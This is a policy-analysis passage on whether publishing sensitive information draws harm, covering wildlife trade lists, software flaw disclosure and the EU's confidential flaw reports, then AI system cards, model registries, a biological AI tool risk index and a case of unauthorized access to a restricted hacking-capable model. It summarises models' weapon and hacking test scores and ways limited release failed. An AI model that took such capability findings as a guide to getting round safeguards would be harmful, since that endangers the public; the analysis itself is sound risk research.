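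Scientific American reports that, according to the group, a species' value can rise when a conservation organisation puts it on a watch list. This would be a form of the attention hazard, since the list's keepers have already picked out the rarest species for the buyer. Stuart compares the buyers to art collectors, who find rarer pieces more desirable.

The theory depends on people valuing rarity. Angulo and Courchamp later acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this when they set out to measure it. Prices of the Chinese cave gecko fit the theory only in part. The first animals sold for $1,500 to $2,000 in importing countries. By 2006, when breeders were selling hundreds of captive-born young geckos every year, the price was about $40, although the wild animals had not become more common. Buyers seem to pay for what is rare in the shops, and captive breeding can break the link between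 price and rarity in the wild.

But breeding didn't end the wild trade. Ngo and colleagues found that the United States imported 16,714 geckos of the genus between 1999 and 2018, and that importers declared 69 per cent of them wild-caught.

Trade statistics show little sign that buyers in general prefer the most threatened animals. Morton and colleagues compared legal trade under CITES from 2000 to 2018 with the Red List, the main international ranking of species by extinction risk. Except among birds, species of least concern had the highest yearly trade volumes. But legal volumes are a poor measure of demand, because threatened animals are hard to find and harder to trade legally. A few determined buyers could also drive a rare species to extinction while adding little to the total volume.

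### The rush before a ban

Besides showing that a species is rare, a list may increase trade by warning traders of a possible ban. CITES has two main lists. Appendix II allows trade with permits, and Appendix I bans commercial trade. Governments have to propose and agree on a move to Appendix I, so traders know in advance that it may happen.

Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007), in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, found that legal trade spiked when CITES planned a trade ban, and concluded that last-minute bans can themselves increase trading. According to The Student Zone (2007), they also warned that a ban may then drive illegal trade underground, and called for more proactive, swift and flexible management.

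Whether the rush to export before a ban outweighs the ban's benefits depends on how well the ban works. Suppose dealers normally export 100 animals a year, but export 150 in the year before a ban. If smugglers still take 60 a year afterwards, the ban saves 40 animals a year and needs 15 months to make up for the extra 50. If smugglers take 95, it needs ten years. A small population may not last long enough to benefit. Ngo and colleagues estimated that there were 129 adult Cat Ba tiger geckos on the islands they surveyed in April 2018, and dealers told them that a typical export deal included at least 20. A deal of 20 would take nearly a sixth of those adults. Females in this group of geckos lay only two or three eggs a year.

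The planned ban may not have caused the whole spike in trade. Governments tend to propose bans for species whose trade is already growing, so some of the rise might have come anyway. Part of it may also be dealers hurrying to get legal papers for animals they already had. Still, one would expect traders to rush to buy before a deadline, and similar rushes happen outside the pet trade. Tulloch and colleagues cite "panic clearing" by Australian landholders. After a government report mapped where rare plant communities grew, the landholders removed vegetation to avoid the restrictions that protection would bring.

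Both cases suggest enforcing a restriction as soon as possible after announcing it. A temporary ban during the negotiations would help where the law allows one, though it would also hurt legal traders if the proposal failed.

### Evidence that listing protects species

Some species do better after a trade ban. Emory University (2022) reports a study that compared mammals under a trade ban with mammals whose trade remained legal. On average, a ban was associated with a reduction of up to 17 per cent in the probability that a species was assessed as endangered or worse. The ocelot, the grey wolf, the Guadalupe fur seal and two gazelle species that were endangered when their ban began in 2007 all eventually improved in status after a ban.

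The mammal result is hard to attribute to the ban alone. Governments may be more willing to protect famous animals, which also attract money and reserves, and less willing to restrict a profitable trade. Either tendency could make bans look more effective than they are. The result may also not apply to small reptiles, because smugglers can hide a live gecko more easily than a large mammal such as a gazelle.

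Listing a species also gives information to the people who protect it. Before the 2019 proposal, CITES didn't cover tiger geckos, so nobody monitored the international trade systematically. American import records named the exact species for only about 55 per cent of the animals. A permit system can reveal which species dealers are taking and from where, and it gives customs officers a reason to seize a shipment. A government can get these benefits by listing a species openly while keeping its locations secret.

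### What carries over to other lists

The animals in these cases differ from most sites on infrastructure lists because their locations are often unknown until a biologist publishes them, and an extinct species can't be rebuilt. They are also harder to protect. The owner of a data centre can add a fence, a second power line or a copy of the data elsewhere, but a government that closes a gecko's mountain to visitors can't make the geckos themselves less vulnerable. The case for withholding a colony's coordinates therefore applies less to a data centre's address than to the location of a hidden clinic in a war, or to an undisclosed weak point in a power grid while engineers build a way around it.

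Delayed release, as used for the night parrot, could also work for those weak points. An official who withholds details of a weak point should set a deadline for the protective work and review the secrecy then. Otherwise the owner has little reason to finish the work, and the details may leak before the site is any safer.

Rounding locations works less well for AI sites. It works when searching is slow, as it is for nocturnal lizards in rock cracks. Epoch's staff found Amazon's buildings from the name of a county because they could search it quickly with satellite images. Anyone who rounds a location has to estimate how long an attacker would take to search the remaining area with the best tool they are likely to have. Cheaper images and automated searches keep shortening that time.

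The effect of rarity on price also needs buyers. A saboteur can't sell a power station, so listing it as critical doesn't raise its market value, though it may raise its value as a symbol. The rush before a ban needs only a deadline and something people want to get before it. If a regulator announced months ahead that it would restrict an AI model whose files anyone can download, people who had never wanted the model might save a copy while they could. Unlike a shipment of geckos, those files could still be copied after the ban.

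## Attacks on software flaws after they are published

Software flaws provide the best measurements of what attackers do after publication, because security programs on millions of computers record the attacks. By comparison, nobody has counted collectors' visits to a lizard colony before and after a scientific paper about it.

### How a flaw becomes public

A software flaw begins as a programming mistake that testers miss. The company that makes the software, an outside researcher or an attacker may be the first to find it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to write a repair, called a patch, before publishing the flaw. Supporters of full disclosure would publish at once, even without a patch, because they expect companies to delay the patch otherwise.

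When a flaw becomes public, an authorised body gives it a number in an international scheme called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The software's maker usually releases a patch that day or soon afterwards. Users then have to install it, and some take years. An attack that uses a flaw before it is public is called a zero-day attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and owners can act on it, usually by installing a patch. 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison* counted 1,807 entries on 30 November 2026. A similar European Union list had 92, 72 of which were also in the American catalogue.

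The catalogue helps because attackers never seem to use most published flaws. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, equal to 0.8 per cent of the number disclosed. An administrator who can't repair everything at once can start with the flaws that attackers have used.

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue after attackers have found it, so the catalogue does not lead them to new flaws. A second gang may still learn from it that a flaw can be exploited in practice, which is a mild attention hazard, but the flaw's details and remedy are normally public by then.

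### What the early studies measured

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 decoy computers. The decoys had no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to separate from normal traffic. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random and counted attacks on them during nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003. To separate the effect of publication from any general rise in attacks, they compared flaws that became public with flaws that stayed secret over the same period.

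Publishing a flaw without a patch raised attacks by about 0.74 a day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public lowered them by 0.48 a day. Publishing a previously secret flaw together with its patch raised attacks by only 0.25 a day, about a third as much.

Patches also helped attackers, probably because a patch shows where the mistake was. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after a flaw was published without one.

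These numbers are rough. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and in another analysis in the paper, patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. The decoys recorded attempted attacks but not damage, and they couldn't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, had far more data, from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched records of past downloads to see when each file first appeared. They identified a zero-day attack when a file was circulating before anyone had disclosed the flaw. They found 18 flaws exploited in this way, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and one for 30 months.

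The number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. Part of this rise comes from how the researchers counted attacks. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the files, and afterwards they counted detections by anti-virus software, which recognises attacks much better once the software's makers know about the flaw. This change in method might explain a doubling, but it can hardly explain a 100,000-fold rise.

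Attackers seem to read disclosures closely. Of the other flaws from those years that attackers eventually used, 42 per cent were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also found that the risk of a first attack was higher after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

### When more attacks do less damage

A rise in attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in damage, because many of the attacks fail. Arora and colleagues include this in their model of an attacker who strikes computers at random:

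successful attacks = attacks × share of computers with the flaw × share of those still unpatched

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers strike 1,000 computers a day and a fifth of all computers have the flaw. With no patch, 200 attacks succeed each day. If three-quarters of the affected computers get a patch, attackers have to strike 4,000 computers a day to succeed 200 times. In general, publication reduces successful attacks if the number of attacks is multiplied by less than 1 divided by the unpatched share of affected computers. If 99 per cent are patched, attacks could rise a hundredfold without increasing the number that succeed.

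Few flaws are patched on 99 per cent of machines within weeks. The larger increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured would therefore probably mean more successful attacks for some time after publication, even with a good patch.

But publication also changes who is attacked. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had each been used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Attackers tend to save a secret flaw for chosen targets, such as a company whose data they want, and those targets have almost no defence. Publication exposes many more people to an attack that they can prevent.

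### Attacks now come within days, or before the patch

The measurements from 2002 to 2012 are now mainly of historical interest, because attackers have become much faster. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers first exploit a flaw seven days before its patch is released, on average. A few long-running zero-day attacks can pull this average down, however, so the typical flaw could still come under attack only after its patch. For example, if attackers first exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would also be seven days before the patch.

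Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Part of the drop may be because CISA became quicker at confirming attacks. The number of serious new flaws that attackers used rose from 71 to 146 over the same period, though better detection could account for some of the increase.

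RIA's *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* (2026), a review by Estonia's state cybersecurity authority, describes several groups using a flaw in React, a widely used web technology, to attack servers within hours of the flaw's disclosure. Publication may have guided those attacks. The review also describes break-ins at two Estonian state authorities, where the attackers most likely used flaws in network devices before the manufacturer had released updates, in which case publication can't have guided them.

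Rapid7 attributes much of the faster exploitation of published flaws to AI and automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). It thinks attackers are doing familiar things faster, and that their aims and sophistication haven't changed much. This is plausible, because AI models are good at studying patches and adapting old attack code. But the timing figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary automation or a growing number of attackers, and Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks.

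Defenders have not kept up with attackers. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. An attacker who needs five days to exploit a flaw would have nearly three months to use it against those providers.

The American catalogue should shorten that delay, partly because a 2021 order required US federal civilian agencies to repair listed flaws by set dates. Its effect is hard to isolate because owners would probably hurry to repair a flaw under attack even if CISA didn't list it. Comparing listed and unlisted flaws would therefore overstate the catalogue's effect. A fairer test would compare agencies bound by the deadlines with similar organisations that are free to ignore them.

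### Why silence leaves users exposed

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while no attacker knows about it, and the software's maker usually can't tell whether one does. A RAND study of more than 200 undisclosed flaws found that such flaws can go undetected for years, according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). That supports silence to some extent, because a flaw that nobody else finds does no harm. But Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers used flaws for an average of 312 days without their victims knowing.

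Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the software company to fix it. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that companies released patches sooner when a flaw became public early. In theoretical work, they had concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a fixed period before publication can push companies to finish the patch. Researchers who compared the total costs and benefits of full disclosure reached conflicting conclusions, partly because few had data from real computers.

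A coming disclosure can set off attacks, much as a planned trade ban can set off a rush to export animals. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which the attackers sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to use the flaw while it still worked. Publishing soon after the decision to publish leaves less time for such attacks.

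### Europe's confidential reports

The EU added a confidential system to this public one. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices, have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. They report through a single online platform run by ENISA (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the attack to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available.

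These reports often concern flaws that have no patch yet, so the law limits who sees them. The table summarises the rules in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024).

| Recipient | What it normally receives | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Response team in the manufacturer's main EU country | The whole report | None |
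| ENISA | The whole report, at the same time | Only an outline in rare cases, for example if wider sharing poses an imminent high risk |
| Response teams in other countries where the product is available | The whole report, without delay | The first team may delay all or part of it |
| Authorities that enforce product rules | What they need for that task | The rest stays with the response teams |
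| The public | An entry in the European Vulnerability Database once the flaw is publicly known, in agreement with the manufacturer | Earlier warnings where the public needs them to prevent or limit a severe incident |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) specifies when the first team may delay sharing a report. The team may wait if the manufacturer expects to offer a remedy within 72 hours, but must share the report if the remedy doesn't arrive in time. It may also wait if the report alone would let even unskilled attackers exploit the flaw, or if a partial report gives the other teams enough to protect people. It can leave out a team whose own security is in doubt, and stop using the platform if someone has broken into it. In the cases that depend on a report's content, the danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and ordinary limits on handling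 the report must not be enough to contain that danger.

### A store of unrepaired flaws as a target

A confidential list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing, unlike a public list, which everybody already has. Critics warned of this danger before the law was final. In October 2023, EFF, an American digital-rights group, joined 56 experts from organisations including Google and the research group Citizen Lab in an open letter. The letter, republished as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warns that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of flaws without remedies, a "tempting target for malicious actors". Even a report without technical details could help attackers, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists may be able to reconstruct it.

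The experts also feared that governments would use the reports to spy, and that companies would become less willing to hear from outside researchers if every report led to official notifications. They wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only after a fix was publicly available, and governments to promise not to use the reports for surveillance or attacks.

Secret hacking tools can be stolen and used in attacks. In 2017 a group published hacking tools that it had taken from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry malware used one of them to spread. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many computer owners had not installed it.

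The law only partly addressed the critics' concerns. It counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, so a researcher's authorised test doesn't trigger a report. The law also requires strict security and need-to-know sharing for information about flaws that have no remedy. But manufacturers still have to report within 24 hours, whether or not a patch exists, and Article 16 doesn't forbid governments from using what they learn for their own hacking.

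Otmar Lendl replies for the response teams in *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025), published by Austria's national team, CERT.at. He points out that passing a report to other national teams is very different from publishing it. Teams can leave out attack code that the others don't need, and they mark sensitive material with labels that restrict who may see it and what they may do with it. With enough detail, the recipients can scan their own country for affected systems and warn the owners. Lendl would not accept even a promised patch as a reason for delay, since manufacturers have often promised one for the next day and failed to deliver. The Commission allowed that exception anyway, with its limit of 72 hours.

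His reply addresses careless sharing better than theft, because a label doesn't stop a thief. More recipients also mean more places to break into. If each of 27 national teams had, say, a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24 per cent. Excluding a compromised team helps only after somebody notices the break-in.

How much a thief would gain depends on how quickly manufacturers repair their products. Suppose they report 150 flaws a year, roughly the number of serious new flaws that Rapid7 saw attackers use in 2025. About six flaws would be unrepaired on any day if each repair took two weeks (150 × 14 ÷ 365), and about 75 if it took six months. An intruder who stayed unnoticed would do more harm than a one-time thief, because they would see every new report as it arrived. At least one attacker already knows each of these flaws,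 so the store is less dangerous than a collection of flaws that nobody has used.

The platform is less than three months old, so it is too early to settle the argument from its record. ENISA could reduce the risk by deleting technical details from the platform once the teams have acted on them and keeping the most sensitive ones out of the central system.

### A fix usually exists

Attackers clearly use published flaws, often within days, so the harm from publication is easier to see here than in most of the other cases. It is tolerable mainly because a fix usually exists. Companies had issued patches for 251 of the 328 flaws in Arora and colleagues' sample, and CISA requires a remedy for every entry in its catalogue. Also, no authority can privately reach all of the millions of software owners, which is one of the conditions under which Swire expects disclosure to help defenders.

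Publishing a flaw is much harder to justify when users can't get a repair. Some devices are too old for their makers to support, and the only remedy is to disconnect them, which a hospital may be unable to do with a scanner it uses every day. A published flaw in such a device is like the published location of a colony, because attackers can use the information for as long as the device is in use. The same problem arises with a dangerous capability in an AI model that people have already downloaded, since its developer can't make them install a safer version.

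## Reports and registers of dangerous AI capabilities

AI companies regularly say publicly that their own products might help someone build a weapon or break into computers. They do this mainly in system cards, long documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators also publish reports, and some groups compare models from several companies. Together these documents form a loose public list of dangerous capabilities that nobody manages as a whole.

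### What one system card contains

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky requests about biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations may use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both forms and gives some results as exact scores and others only as ratings or totals.

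| What testers examined | What Anthropic reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts planning a chemical or biological attack with the model's help | Each expert's ratings of the model's help and the plan's feasibility | The plans |
| Difficult questions about viruses | A score of 0.58, against 0.221 for the average expert | The questions and answers |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | Full marks for 1 of 10 pathogens | The designs |
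| Attacking known flaws in the Firefox browser | A working attack in 245 of 250 attempts | The attack code |
| Finding new flaws in up-to-date open-source programs | The top grade on 17 targets | Which programs they were |
| Speeding up Anthropic's own research | No sustained doubling of the pace because of AI | Many of the internal measurements |

In the card's overall assessment, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concludes that the model can't replace the rare specialists a team would need to invent a new weapon, partly because its plans contained errors that only knowledgeable users caught. Publishing that weakness is fairly safe, and may discourage a novice.

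The expert ratings are rough. Biologists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Outsiders can't tell who was right because they can't see the plans the experts rated.

For hacking, Anthropic gives more detail where a fix exists. It names the Firefox version because Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed the flaws in the next one. For the search for new flaws, it names the collection of 228 open-source projects it drew on, but not the programs in which the model succeeded. The public scores come from Mythos with its safeguards off. Fable passes most risky hacking requests to an older, weaker model, so most readers of the card can't use the ability those scores describe.

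Developers may withhold test details to keep the tests valid as well as to prevent harm. If test questions become public, they can end up in the data developers use to train later models, and the tests then measure memory. For two of the biology tests, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished genetic sequences to prevent this.

AI developers can report more about a dangerous capability when they test it with a harmless substitute task. In an exercise reported by Anthropic, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Anthropic could name the organism and describe the mistakes because the participants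 were protecting plants. But the exercise is weaker evidence about weapons than a direct test would be, since skill at defending crops may not carry over to attacking people.

### Who judges the redactions?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

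Under the law, developers also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, so the state combines open publication with something like a private register.

But the developer makes the first decision about what to hide, and the law doesn't require an outside reviewer to check it. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence. These measures help after something has gone wrong, but they don't help a reader tell today whether a redaction covers a weapon design or something that would embarrass the developer.

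Anthropic goes further in some of its risk reports, which assess all its models together. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic said that its internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees could read the redacted text, and that some outside reviewers would be able to. It asks them all to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section on AI that automates research in the February 2026 risk report, and then an updated review (METR, 2026). According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that the public can't see and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They try to mark each place where a conclusion rests on non-public evidence. This is a good compromise because readers learn how much they are taking on trust.

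Anthropic still chooses who sees the information it withholds from the public. The contents page of the February report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", so the public doesn't know its subject. For the September card, METR estimated the upper limit of the model's abilities using a source it couldn't disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August risk report hid an incident from the public, and that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have demanded an outside audit but hadn't.

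### One finding under three designs

Open publication, a confidential register and a clearing house would each handle a dangerous finding differently. In an invented example, testers discover on day 0 that a new model lets people with little training write working attacks on an old valve controller used at 400 water plants. The developer plans to release the model on day 30. The controller's maker needs 30 days to write a patch, and ten plants a day then install it.

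| | Open publication | Confidential register | Clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Testers and developer know | Testers and developer know | Testers and developer know |
| Day 2 | No change | No change | Coordinator, cyber agency and controller's maker know |
| Day 30 | Everyone knows, including attackers | Registry officials know | No change, and the patch is nearly ready |
| Last plant repaired | Day 100 | No date unless officials pass on the warning | Day 72 |
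| Public notice | Day 30 | Possibly never | Day 90 |

**Open publication.** The maker and the attackers learn of the weakness on the same day. Attackers who need five days to exploit it, the median that Rapid7 measured for published software flaws, could strike from day 35. All 400 plants would be exposed until the patch arrived on day 60, and the last until day 100. But nobody can suppress the finding, and plant owners missing from officials' contact lists also hear of it.

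Developers can warn defenders before they publish. Anthropic did something similar by giving selected organisations its Mythos models first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. But the company decided who counted as a defender, and a small water plant is unlikely to be chosen.

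*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers tell the government in confidence how large their models are, how they trained them and what they know the models can do. Using an unregistered model would be illegal. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed proposal. Developers would register a model before release and review its entry twice a year. Each entry would include the results of safety tests, the computing power used in training and the security measures protecting the model. The register would be "pragmatically confidential and secure", and companies that failed to register would be fined.

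In the example, officials would therefore learn of the capability by day 30. If testers discovered it just after release, however, it might not reach the register until the next half-yearly review, up to six months later. Both proposals are meant mainly to show governments which models exist, who is responsible for them and where new rules might be necessary, rather than to give warnings. McKernon and colleagues expect a register to help countries share information quickly in an emergency, but the water plants would benefit only if an official recognised the danger and passed on a warning.

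The public would learn little from the register, though at least each model's name would have to be visible so that customers could check it was registered. Hadfield and colleagues accept that new policies for publishing more may be worthwhile in future, but they want to protect commercial details now.

A register is also worth stealing, like Europe's store of unrepaired software flaws. Hadfield and colleagues would make it less valuable to thieves by leaving the models and training data with the developers. McKernon and colleagues want a description of security measures, which is more dangerous because a thief could use it to plan how to break in and copy a model. The register could instead record that an inspector had checked the measures, and the company could keep the description.

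*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, adapts the coordinated disclosure of software flaws to AI. It proposes that Congress appoint a government coordinator. Developers and independent researchers would send the coordinator evidence of capabilities that could cause or prevent serious harm. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to working groups of "defender" agencies, which would analyse them and prepare a response. Some reporting could be mandatory and some voluntary.

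The controller's maker would learn of the weakness on day 2 and finish the patch on day 32, and the last plant would install it on day 72. If the coordinator published the weakness after 90 days, a common limit in software, every plant would already have the patch. This depends on the weakness staying secret for those 72 days. It also depends on the coordinator recognising which reports matter, so IAPS wants a common language for describing and sorting them. IAPS recommends that developers set up a way for outside researchers to report capabilities to them, since the person who finds a problem may have no contacts in government.

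This design needs a fixed date for public notice, as the disclosure of software flaws does. Without one, the controller's maker could keep asking for more time, and an agency that wanted to use the capability for spying would have a reason to agree.

### When defenders have nothing to patch

The clearing house works well in the example because somebody can repair the controller. If a model instead gave real help with a dangerous virus, health agencies could not quickly remove people's vulnerability to it, since a vaccine may take years. The coordinator could still warn DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully and ask hospitals to prepare, but a 90-day deadline would run out long before either defence was complete. A public notice could then state the type and severity of the danger, while the agencies kept the details confidential.

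The effect of a notice about a dangerous capability also depends on where the model runs. When people use the model through the developer's computers, the developer can tighten the safeguards for all users at once. The September card describes such measures, including filters that work during a conversation and quick responses to new ways around them. If people have already downloaded the model, a notice would mainly advertise what their copies can do. A clearing house would be most useful if it were told of the capability before release, while the developer could still decide to keep the model on its own computers.

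### The index of biological tools

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe faced this problem when they published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. The index covers specialised programs that design proteins, predict how a virus will behave or plan experiments. Many are small enough for a university group to build and give away.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) rates 57 tools on their abilities that could be useful for causing harm and on how mature and available they are, then combines the two ratings into one score. To choose the tools, the researchers defined eight categories and found 1,131 tools, 890 through the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, then picked the 57 to cover a range of tasks,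 designs and possible misuses.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The shares describe a deliberately chosen group of advanced tools, so they don't mean that 23 per cent of all biological AI tools are dangerous. More than 13 tools may be dangerous, because 310 on the shortlist never received a score. More than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source, so their developers can't recall them.

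Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index gives these totals but doesn't name the 57 finalists. They interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people with bad intentions. All the tools may be public, but publishing the ranking would be an attention hazard because it would save an attacker the work of sorting them. For example, if an expert needed two days to judge each tool, judging all 1,131 would take 2,262 days, or more than six years. An expert who had the names of the 13 red ones could judge them in 26 days.

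Manlangit and colleagues also unintentionally tested how much protection comes from leaving names out of the index. They wanted to study how the United States and Britain regulate protein-design tools, the category in which the index recommends action on the most tools, so they built a substitute list at a hackathon from Epoch AI's public data on 361 models. They could link 42 models to American institutions and 11 to British ones. They warn that their list differs from the index's and omits some influential tools. An outsider can therefore collect candidates quickly, but reproducing the ranking is much harder.

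The team left its data on which tools pose which risks out of its public files. But its paper names several well-known models when it discusses gaps in the data, which shows how hard it is to write usefully about a field without naming anything in it. Labels on published files can also be misleading. Three of Zakaria's slides, in a file posted for the public, are still marked "not cleared for public release", probably because the label was left over from an earlier version.

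Withholding the names makes it harder to reduce the risk. Manlangit and colleagues examined 18 laws, policies and guidelines and found none with an enforceable rule that applies when a model produces a protein design, before anyone makes the physical material. Where regulators can't act, public pressure on developers is one of the few options left, but nobody can press the developers of an unnamed program. Without the names, owners of websites that host the tools can't add warnings, and scientists who use them don't know to be careful with their copies.

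RAND's next project, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, will publish summaries on a public website and give detailed assessments to trusted government audiences. A calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tool and point them to voluntary safeguards. Whoever scores a tool red should also tell its developers directly, because they are best able to add a safeguard to the next version.

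Controlling access to AI tools could make publishing their names less risky. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose giving different users different levels of access. If a developer checks who may use a powerful tool, an attacker gains much less from learning its name. This can work for new tools, but it is too late for those that people have already copied.

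### Has a published capability drawn misuse?

The best-known incident involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic (2026) still published a full system card for it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's source was anonymous but showed reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, so the report is credible. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside company's systems.

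Anthropic gave the model to its chosen partners on the day of the announcement, which created the opportunity. The announcement may also have drawn the group in, as the timing seems to suggest, but we can't use the date to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the release.

The group got most of what it needed from sources other than the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from earlier leaked information about the company's habits, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement may have told them only the model's name and that it existed. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group focused on gathering information about unreleased models in general, so they had a motive before they heard of this one.

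SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group that gained access used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity, the capability that made it famous. Restricting a model can make it more desirable, which could explain the group's interest better than a wish to attack anyone. The case is good evidence that limited release can fail quickly, but not that publishing test scores attracts attackers.

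Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers more serious attempts. According to WDBO (2026), a Florida radio station, the report describes unnamed people who tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request to help make a virus more harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers used the models to develop such weapons, but the evidence in WDBO's account supports only attempts.

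Neither account says that these people had read a system card. Anyone can ask a chatbot about viruses without knowing its test scores, so the cards may have made no difference. Anthropic could search the conversations for references to its published results, but nobody has reported such a search.

The Mythos Preview card allows a better test because the public got it in April without the model. A card normally appears with its model, so either could cause a later rise in misuse. If attempts at hacking with Anthropic's older models rose after 7 April, and other kinds of misuse didn't, the publicity would be the more likely cause. Anthropic could count those attempts without publishing any of them.

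### What secrecy costs defenders, buyers and researchers

Defenders need some of these findings to fix weaknesses. Zakaria cites a case in which Microsoft researchers found a gap in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and the discovery led to better detection methods. Suppliers need more detail than the public does, which is a reason to send it to them directly.

Comparisons between models help buyers most. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), from an organisation that teaches AI safety, reported that Chinese language models complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American ones. A hospital or school could use such a figure to decide whether a model needs extra filters. A would-be criminal could use it to find the models that refuse least, which may shift misuse from one model to another. But the comparison gives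 criminals little new information, since anyone can find out what a model refuses by asking it. The figures are more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

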